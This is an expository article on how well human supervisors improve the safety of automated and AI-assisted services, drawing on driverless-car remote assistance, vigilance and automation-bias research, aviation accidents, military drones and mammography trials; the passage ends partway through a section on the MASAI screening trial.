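# Human oversight of AI-assisted services and its safety record, from autopilots to remote-operated cars

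## What human supervision of an AI service means and how its effect is measured

Human supervision of an AI service means that software makes or proposes decisions while a person keeps some power over them. Hospitals, banks, airlines and welfare offices run such services. So do operators of driverless taxis, whose remote staff can help a car that gets stuck.

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), a training guide from the engineering society that writes many of the car industry's standards, aims partly to increase public trust. But a passenger or a regulator cannot judge the car's safety from the presence of those staff alone. They also need to know what the staff can do to the car, how often the staff are right when they intervene, and what the car would have done without them.

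In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A person may achieve this by taking over when the system fails, by detecting and overriding its errors, or, hardest of all, by working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can add errors, and that a badly designed arrangement can leave a person responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

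### Approval, monitoring and assistance on request

In supervision by approval, a person must accept, change or reject the system's output before it takes effect. For example, an email program may draft a reply, but it sends nothing until the user presses send. In monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and intervenes if necessary. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, and the driver watches the gap and brakes if it shrinks too far. In assistance on request, the system runs alone until it detects a difficulty and then calls a person, as a self-checkout till calls a shop assistant when an item has the wrong weight.

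The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. The unapproved email stays in the drafts folder and the till with no assistant on duty stays locked, but the unwatched cruise control keeps driving. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes an approval requirement as a gate and a power of veto as a switch. Its example is an automated car that needs a person's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the person overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. Whether a human supervises that car depends on the task, because the same person is a gate for lane changes, a switch for routes and a bystander for emergency braking.

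The range of responses available to the person also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a route planner. The user may only be able to take or ignore a single route, may choose among several, or may answer a series of questions that shape the result.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these arrangements. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines such a human as an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, then criticizes that definition as misleading. Its main criticism is of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person because they worry about an algorithm's weaknesses, and overlook the new problems the combination creates. The paper also notes that correcting errors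 is only one possible job for that person. An organization may want someone to answer for the decision, respect the dignity of the people it affects, or slow the process down, and a person can do any of these well without changing the error rate.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are harsher in *Humanwashing*, calling a typical definition of the phrase "practically meaningless" and comparing the phrase's use in publicity to greenwashing. They advise anyone who encounters it to ask what effect the human has on the decisions and whether there is evidence of that effect. The criticism is fair, but it applies to the label and doesn't establish whether a given arrangement works.

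### Remote assistance and remote driving

Human supervision of driverless cars covers two very different jobs, remote assistance and remote driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless car when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The car's software does all of the driving throughout. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops at unannounced road works and the assistant supplies a path around them. In another, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the software.

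Under SAE International's definition, remote assistance exists "to facilitate trip continuation". A highly automated car should be able to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state, without human help, so without a remote assistant it would usually stay stopped. A stopped car can itself be a hazard, but that hazard differs from the crash a passenger may imagine the assistant preventing.

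Researchers have used "remote assistance" and "remote driving" loosely. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing them by where the remote person's input enters the car's driving system. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and acts on the steering and brakes. If the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, the job is remote assistance. If it goes directly to the controllers or actuators, the job is remote driving. The control room equipment doesn't affect the classification, so someone with a steering wheel and pedals is still an assistant if the car uses the wheel's movement only as evidence that a dark patch ahead is a shadow.

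The test matters for safety because it shows what can catch the remote person's mistakes. The car's software can check an assistant's proposal, replan or refuse, and German law, which Shi and colleagues use as their example, requires the car to keep that ability. But when an assistant marks an area as drivable, the car may disregard an object it had detected there, and the software cannot reliably avoid collisions outside the conditions it was designed for. Shi and colleagues therefore treat continuous monitoring by the assistant as mandatory in that situation. They also count it as assistance when a remote person notices a defect and deactivates the car without a request from the car. That person is in effect monitoring the car, so a job title is not enough to determine which kind of supervision a service has.

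A remote driver's mistakes affect the car's motion more directly, and so does latency. Latency is the delay between an event at the car and its appearance on the remote screen, or between a command and the car's response. SAE International does not count remote driving as driving automation. If a person drives the whole trip remotely, there is no automated driver to supervise, so the natural comparison is with a person driving from inside the car.

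### Person alone, system alone, both together

When software makes the decisions in a service, a complete test compares the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two good outcomes. Augmentation means that the human and AI together do better than the human alone. Synergy means that they do better together than either does alone.

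People can achieve augmentation without synergy, as in an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same across several tasks. People who looked for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people who classified pictures of birds went from 81% to 90%. Both groups did better with the AI than alone, which is augmentation, but only the bird group achieved synergy, because the hotel-review group did four points worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are weaker than an AI at a task are also poor at telling when to trust it.

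Researchers often don't test the system alone. In a later pooled analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had that comparison for only 171 of 1,955 measured effects. As in 2024, the combination on average did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The omission is especially damaging for studying supervision, because a trial of doctors with and without an AI measures whether the AI helps the doctor. Someone who hires the doctor as a safeguard needs to know whether the doctor helps the AI.

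One experiment can compare the person alone, the person with AI, and the AI alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) describes a design that randomly selects the cases in which the decision maker sees the AI's recommendation. The person decides every case, and a statistical method then makes all three comparisons. An organization could test its own service with similar randomization, and it has reason to because, according to MIT Sloan, Vaccaro finds that organizations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

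### When a supervisor reduces errors

Suppose that a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A supervisor puts right a share *c* of those errors, the correction rate, and turns a share *b* of the correct outputs into errors, the spoiling rate. Uncorrected errors then make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all decisions and new errors make up (1 − *e*)*b*, so the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*b*.

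This is lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*b*. In words, the supervisor must correct more errors than they create.

If a supervisor corrects 60% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs, whether supervision helps depends on how often the system errs. At a 10% error rate, 10,000 decisions contain 1,000 errors. The supervisor corrects 600 of them but spoils 90 of the 9,000 correct outputs, which leaves 490 errors, or 4.9%. If engineers reduce the system's error rate to 1% and the supervisor performs as before, the supervisor corrects 60 of the 100 errors but spoils 99 of the 9,900 correct outputs. That leaves 139 errors, or 1.39%, which is worse than the system alone.

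Supervision breaks even when the system's error rate is *b*/(*b* + *c*), here about 1.6%. As *e* approaches zero, the final error rate approaches *b*, so with a very reliable system the supervisor introduces nearly all the remaining errors. If the system errs once in a thousand decisions, a supervisor who corrects 60% of errors must spoil fewer than about 6 in 10,000 correct outputs to reduce the overall error rate.

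Measured rates can be much less favorable than those in the example. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that assesses teaching videos, planted errors among the AI's outputs and asked experts to check them. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct outputs. If every objection had led to a change, checking would have removed more errors than it added only if the AI erred more than about 18.5% of the time. In practice, the experts' revisions did not match their objections. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

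The two rates also vary with circumstances. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as signal detection, the theory of how people tell a faint signal from noise. A checker has some ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a threshold of suspicion at which they act. Lowering the threshold raises both the correction rate and the spoiling rate. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on the ratio of correct outputs to errors, which is 9 to 1 in the first half of the example and 99 to 1 in the second. An ideal checker would therefore require evidence eleven times as strong before changing the improved system's output, and on average would never make the results worse. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who receive an AI's advice and reaches the compatible result that readiness to accept the advice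 improves accuracy when the AI is the better judge and can reduce it when the person is.

Real supervisors seem to adapt less helpfully. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. If the correction rate in the example fell to 30% as the system improved, the final error rate would be 1.69%. A supervisor who sees few errors may also stop intervening altogether. The supervisor would then no longer spoil correct outputs either, and the service would be exactly as safe as its software.

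### Formal conditions and seven clinical datasets

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove when synergy occurs in yes-or-no decisions to which a person and an algorithm each contribute a judgment. Their two conditions concern cases where the person and the algorithm disagree. Human Correction holds if the algorithm is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the person's judgment. Algorithmic Correction holds if the person is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the algorithm's. If the final decision always follows their shared judgment when they agree, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, Human Correction alone is necessary and sufficient.

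Under that proviso, Human Correction is equivalent to the inequality *ec* > (1 − *e*)*b*. A person can then fix the algorithm's errors or spoil its correct outputs only by overriding it, so Human Correction holds exactly when correct overrides are more common than wrong ones.

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis unaided, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The correction and spoiling rates below are calculated from their published case counts.

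| Diagnostic task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correction rate | Spoiling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
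| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

Synergy appeared in three of the seven: the spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and the colorectal lesions. A correction rate means little on its own. Radiologists reading the knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 42% in the colorectal study, but their final accuracy was still lower than the AI's because they also went wrong on a fifth of the cases it had right.

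In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm reduces the human corrections that synergy depends on. Their counts fit this explanation poorly. When the clinician had been right and the AI wrong, clinicians gave way to the AI in 9% to 15% of cases in the four failures, compared with 36% in the successful colorectal study. Most of the damage in the failures came from clinicians who kept a wrong diagnosis after the AI had produced the right one. A simpler explanation is that a better AI leaves clinicians fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to reject.

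There are only seven datasets, and five of them used a simulated AI. All of the clinicians had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. A person who watches an automated car, or who answers its request for help, usually has no such independent judgment to rely on.

### Severity, referred cases and other causes of safety

The formula gives every error equal weight, but some errors in traffic do more harm than others. An assistant who needlessly keeps a car waiting delays the passengers by some minutes, while one who mistakes a solid object for an empty bag may cause a collision. Multiplying each side of the inequality by the average harm of its errors accounts for this difference. In the example with the improved system, the supervisor corrects 60 errors and creates 99, so supervision still reduces total harm if an average corrected error is more than 1.65 times as harmful as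 an average new one. Supervision can also reduce the number of errors while increasing total harm.

Volume matters as well. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate: harmful approvals rise by half.

When software asks people for help only with cases it is unsure of, those people see an unusually hard sample. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyzes this arrangement, in which the software decides high-confidence cases itself and sends ambiguous ones to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 low-confidence items meant for human judgment. Showing participants its two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the items it had right. On the items it had wrong,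 the gain was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A low success rate on referred cases is therefore weak evidence that the staff are bad at their work. The success rate also gives no evidence about the errors the software makes with confidence, because those cases are not referred.

For this kind of supervision, the correction rate is the share of its would-be errors that the system refers to staff, multiplied by the share of those that staff resolve correctly. Suppose a system refers half of the cases it would otherwise get wrong and staff resolve 90% of them correctly. The correction rate is then 45%, and even perfect staff could not raise it above 50%. But staff also cannot spoil decisions they never see. If the system refers 2% of the cases it would have got right, and staff get 5% of those wrong, the spoiling rate is only 0.1%. With a system that errs 1% of the time, the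 final error rate is then about 0.65%, which is an improvement, whereas the reviewer of every decision made things worse. A reliable system may gain more from occasional help than from constant review, provided that it can detect the cases it is likely to get wrong.

A service may also be safe for reasons unrelated to its supervisors. A driverless fleet with remote staff on duty can have few crashes because the software is good, because the cars keep to slow and familiar streets, or because the operator suspends service in bad weather. Shi and colleagues make the car's own software responsible for avoiding collisions within the car's design limits. An investigator cannot determine the staff's contribution from the fleet's crash rate alone, and would also need to know how often the cars requested help, what the staff answered, and what each car would have done without an answer.

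## Monitoring autopilots and flying drones, 1948 to the 2010s

Aviation had to work out what a supervisor contributes long before driverless cars existed. An autopilot can hold height and heading for hours, and it seemed reasonable that a trained person could watch a reliable machine and step in if it failed. The British made a similar assumption about radar during the Second World War. In a short history of the research that followed, Noyes notes that radar operators worked eight-hour shifts when little was known about how long people can watch for rare events.

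*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, describes how airborne observers searching their screens for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they watched. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why their performance declined.

### Mackworth's clock

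Mackworth published the main experiment in 1948. Military personnel watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to report it. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer made 12 of these jumps in 20 minutes, and that sessions lasted one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

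Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A break restored performance completely. Warning people to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect, but a telephone message urging them to try harder improved performance sharply. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, telling watchers how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline.

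Watchers do detect fewer signals over time, but people sometimes overstate the decline. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that for stationary signals the loss was small and nearly all of it occurred in the first 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces results from three laboratories in which watchers were unreliable from the start and became somewhat worse. One group's detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%, and the other two groups' rates fell from around 70% to a little over 50%.

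Mackworth's signals were also far more frequent than autopilot failures, at one every 100 seconds on average. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so the clock test probably overestimates how well someone would detect a fault after months without one.

False reports usually decline along with correct ones. Many researchers therefore think that watchers become more cautious about reporting, which lowers both the correction rate and the spoiling rate. *The vigilance decrement* gives weight to another possibility, that people stop paying attention for parts of the watch. It is hard to tell from the scores which has happened, but a cautious watcher may need feedback, while one who has stopped paying attention needs a break or a different job.

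### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the vigilance findings part of a much broader argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

The argument starts with designers who regard the operator as unreliable. They automate what they can and leave people the tasks that were too hard to automate. The operator's remaining jobs are to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

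Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. Something is usually wrong when an operator has to take over, so operators face the hardest version of the task with little recent practice.

The operator also has to understand the fault. This requires knowledge that people retain by using it, and a picture of what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to form this picture. An operator who must act at once has to decide without it. The first automated plants may have avoided this problem because former manual operators monitored them, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have their skills.

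Mackworth's results suggested that even if the operator only has to watch and call someone else, an alarm should do the watching. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. A more basic problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the company installed it to make those decisions faster and better than the operator can. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

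Bainbridge's first remedy is to shut the process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. For processes that can't be shut down, such as an aircraft in flight, Bainbridge recommends simulator practice, short spells of manual control, and machines that fail obviously instead of compensating for a fault until it is beyond control. The last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

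Bainbridge based this on argument rather than an experiment, and one step is too strong. She says it is impossible to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, but most groups in the vigilance studies still caught more than half of the signals after that. Her points about skill and context do not depend on that step, and they matter more for anyone who has to take control suddenly.

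### Testing people who have an automatic helper

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the related idea that steady reliability itself makes people stop checking. Forty people flew a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

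After about 20 minutes, people monitoring the routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives the detection rates as 33% with constant reliability and 82% with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well under either condition. The problem therefore arose when people had to monitor predictable automation while doing other work, as pilots do in a cockpit.

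In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the same experiment in detail. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick and pressing buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automatic aid that told them when to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

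The aid gave no prompt on six of the experiment's 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these misses errors of omission. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. These were errors of commission. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

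Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid was right in most events, and it helped a great deal in those.

The same figures show that the students barely improved on the aid. A machine that carried out every prompt by itself would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. The students corrected about 47% of the aid's 12 errors but spoiled about 5.6% of its 88 correct prompts, a net gain of less than one event in 100. At those rates, supervision would have made results worse if the aid's error rate had been below about 11%. This calculation goes beyond what Skitka set out to test, but it shows how little a half-attentive supervisor can add to a fairly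 good machine.

Skitka tested whether adding a second person would help, and found that 96 students working in pairs did no better than 48 working alone. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction, or telling people that they must verify, did not help either. Explicit training about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. The students were not pilots, and their aid erred 12 times in 100, which is far worse than an autopilot. But Skitka reports that a companion simulator study also found the bias in professional two-pilot crews.

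### Überlingen

People can also trust a machine too little. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. Both carried collision-avoidance systems, which communicate with each other and give the two crews opposite instructions.

A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. They had begun to do so when their collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb. One of the crew pointed this out, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the order seven seconds after the climb command, which may have persuaded the crew to keep descending, according to Learmount's report on the flight recorders for FlightGlobal. The crew also ignored a second, more urgent command to climb. Meanwhile,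 the 757's crew had followed their own system's command and were descending too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

A person's instruction overrode the automatic one, which was correct. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident bureau, the BFU, does not blame only the crew. The controller was working alone at two positions, with some equipment out of service for maintenance, and could not see the collision-avoidance systems' instructions to the pilots. The international rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory.

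Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, held that the automatic command takes priority over almost everything except avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. International rules are now much the same. They remove pilots' discretion when pilots have neither the time nor the information to use it well.

A near-collision in January 2001 had already shown the danger. A Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend, against an automatic command to climb, and nearly hit another airliner. A last-moment manoeuvre by sight prevented the collision but injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators called for clearer rules, but the rules changed only after Überlingen.

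### Crews that saved the aircraft

Accident reports are a biased sample, since flights on which the crew solved a problem seldom produce a report. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes safety engineers for treating variation in human performance mainly as a liability. It argues that training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances.

In October 2008, a faulty data unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 caused the flight-control computers to pitch the aircraft sharply down twice over the Indian Ocean off Western Australia. The captain pulled back at once, and the aircraft responded after a short delay. The crew then flew it by hand while false warnings continued, and landed about 50 minutes later. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report, at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, but nobody died.

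On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew, who had an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim that the software was using, a step in the standard checklist for runaway trim, and reached Jakarta. On the aircraft's next flight, the following morning, a different crew faced the same fault and did not take that step. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

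The two flights come close to a natural experiment. They show that a human supervisor can keep a defect from causing an accident, but that this depends heavily on the arrangements around the supervisor. According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 report, the first crew's written account of the defect did not mention that they had used the checklist, so the second crew was not told the most useful thing the first had learned. Aviation has institutions for passing on such knowledge, including the confidential incident-reporting system that NASA has run in the United States since 1976, but they don't always do so overnight.

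*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook et al., 2019), cites an estimate that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. The estimate is useful because crash counts leave out problems that pilots handle safely. But most malfunctions are minor, many have nothing to do with automation, and nobody knows how many of those flights would have ended badly if the pilots hadn't acted.

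### Remotely piloted military aircraft

The supervisor of a remotely piloted aircraft is not on board. The US Air Force flew the Predator, a surveillance drone that it later armed, from the 1990s until 2018. Typically one crew, often in the United States, flew most of the mission by satellite, and another crew near the runway handled take-off and landing because the satellite link's delay made landing too difficult.

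Early military drones had a poor safety record. The usual measure is the Class A mishap, meaning a death, a destroyed aircraft or damage above a set cost, which was then $1 million. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, put the Predator's rate at 32 per 100,000 flight hours. By 2012, according to a Bloomberg analysis, the Predator, the larger Reaper and the high-altitude Global Hawk together had a rate of 9.3, compared with 3.0 for the Air Force's whole fleet. Safety improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the figures cover different mixes of aircraft.

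The remaining gap cannot be attributed to moving the pilot to the ground alone, because the drones were also new designs that cost less than most crewed aircraft and had less backup equipment. Commanders could also risk them more freely because nobody was on board. The comparison also depends on the unit of measurement. A drone may fly for 20 hours between take-off and landing, while a fighter may land after two. A rate per flight hour therefore spreads a drone's riskiest moments over much more flying and makes it look safer than a rate per landing would.

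*Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, 2006) examined 221 mishaps across the US military services over ten years. Human factors contributed to 133 of them, or 60%. In the Air Force, the best predictors of unsafe acts by crews were their equipment and lapses in attention or perception. Because the 60% is a share of mishaps, it is a poor measure of how good the crews were. It would rise if engineers fixed every engine fault and crews performed exactly as before.

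Automating take-off and landing seems to have helped. In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, Williams (2004) found human factors in about two-thirds of accidents involving the Predator, which pilots landed by hand using a camera in its nose. The share was 21% for the Army's Shadow, which used a catapult for launch and an automatic system for landing. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Hunter by sight, and nearly half of its human-factors accidents happened during landing.

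These were different aircraft with different missions, so the comparison is suggestive at best, and the Shadow's landing system also caused some accidents. Automation moved some human errors to an earlier stage. In 1999 a Global Hawk ran off a taxiway because it followed a mission plan that contained a taxi speed of 155 knots, an error no one had noticed beforehand.

### From the air to the road

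Several of these findings should apply to road vehicles with little change. People who watch a reliable car have the same trouble staying attentive as people who watch a reliable autopilot, and studies of drivers using partial automation support this. A remote assistant who answers a call from a stopped car starts without the understanding of the situation that Bainbridge's operators took a quarter of an hour or more to build, and has to form it from camera images. Remote staff also depend on a data link, as drone crews do, and need a plan for losing it. Skitka's results with pairs suggest that a second watcher may not make up for the lapses of the first.

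The biggest difference between overseeing aircraft and overseeing cars is the time available to react. The Tupolev's crew had 43 seconds from the controller's first order and still could not resolve a contradiction between two sources. A driver may have two or three seconds when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Aircraft also fly far apart in controlled airspace, whereas a car passes within a metre or two of strangers all day. Even an alert person overseeing a car remotely therefore has less chance of preventing a sudden collision.

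Unlike an airliner at 36,000 feet, a car on most streets can use Bainbridge's preferred remedy, automatic shutdown, because it can stop. This turns many urgent takeovers into requests that can wait a minute. However, an airliner has two pilots with licences, recurrent simulator training and checklists, and a Predator had its own crew, whereas a remote-assistance centre may have one person for many cars. The aviation record is therefore evidence of what that person can achieve only to the extent that the service operator provides comparable training, procedures and reporting.

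## Computer aids and AI in medicine, 1998 to 2026

Medicine has tested human supervision more rigorously than aviation has, because hospitals can choose at random which patients' scans a machine helps to read, and can later find out which patients were ill. Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, in which radiologists examine X-rays (mammograms) of apparently healthy women and recall those with suspicious images for further tests. Screening finds cancer in only about five women in a thousand, so radiologists, like the people who watched Mackworth's clock, are looking for something that rarely appears.

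### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. The software marks areas that might be cancer. A radiologist should study the image unaided first, then check the marks for anything they missed and decide which, if any, deserve follow-up and which are false alarms.

American radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

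Some early tests were encouraging. In 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* described 19 radiologists reading 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was found only after a negative screening. The radiologists identified 32% of the cancers without CAD and 42% with it, but the share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 17% to 24%.

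Joshua Fenton and colleagues then examined ordinary practice in a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states, described in NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Seven facilities adopted CAD during the study, creating a natural experiment. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women, and 20% more women had a biopsy, with no clear gain in early detection. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly clear, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician.

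Fenton's data came from the first years of CAD, when radiologists were new to the software and most mammograms were still on film. Lehman and colleagues therefore compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologist catches, was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

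Among the 107 radiologists who read images both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This difference is weak evidence that CAD caused harm, because most of these radiologists used CAD nearly all the time, leaving relatively few unaided readings, and they may have used it more on difficult images. It is safer to conclude that CAD brought no measurable benefit in ordinary American practice. Lehman and colleagues put its cost at more than $400 million a year.

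CAD did better in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomized trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. The single reader detected 87.2% of the cancers and the pair 87.7%, but the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Since a second reader normally finds extra cancers, this suggests that CAD helped the single reader, which is hard to reconcile with the American results. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that CAD might help radiologists properly trained to use it.

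### Why a promising aid failed in the clinic

Part of the explanation is that cancer was far more common in the 2003 test than it is in screening. A quarter of the test cases were cancers, so detecting 10 percentage points more of them seemed worth a 7-point rise in false alarms. Among a thousand women at a screening clinic, about five have cancer. The same changes there would find an average of 0.5 more cancers and recall about 70 more healthy women.

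Lehman and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which CAD lets radiologists find 20% more cancers, or one more per 1,000 women. To find that additional cancer, a radiologist would have to pick out one useful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Someone who has rejected thousands of marks has good reason to reject the next. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large reader study in which the marks did not affect radiologists' judgments in either direction.

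A missing mark can also mislead radiologists. In another reader study they cite, radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal when CAD had not marked them. Skitka's students made the same kind of error when their aid gave no prompt.

Some of the early trials could not have detected this problem. In a common design, the radiologist recorded a judgment, turned on the software's marks and recorded a second judgment, and the researchers credited CAD with any cancers reported only the second time. A radiologist who read less carefully the first time, knowing that the software would follow, would have made CAD look better.

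After Lehman's results appeared, Fenton's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* urged Congress to stop paying for CAD and argued that society should delay broad investment in new medical technologies until large studies prove that they work in practice. The same principle applies to a remote-assistance centre. A demonstration in which staff solve difficult scenes is like the 2003 test, because it contains far more trouble than an ordinary shift and the staff know to look for it.

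### MASAI: software that decides how many people look

Modern systems learn from large collections of mammograms and are much more accurate than the old CAD programs. The main trial of such a system is MASAI, which ran in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the trial's design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

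In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the images without them. They had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% of women unless the alarm was obviously false. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

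Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score, expecting a low one to make them less inclined to recall a healthy woman and a high one to make them less likely to miss a cancer. In effect, the design used automation bias to adjust the radiologists' threshold of suspicion to the likelihood of disease.

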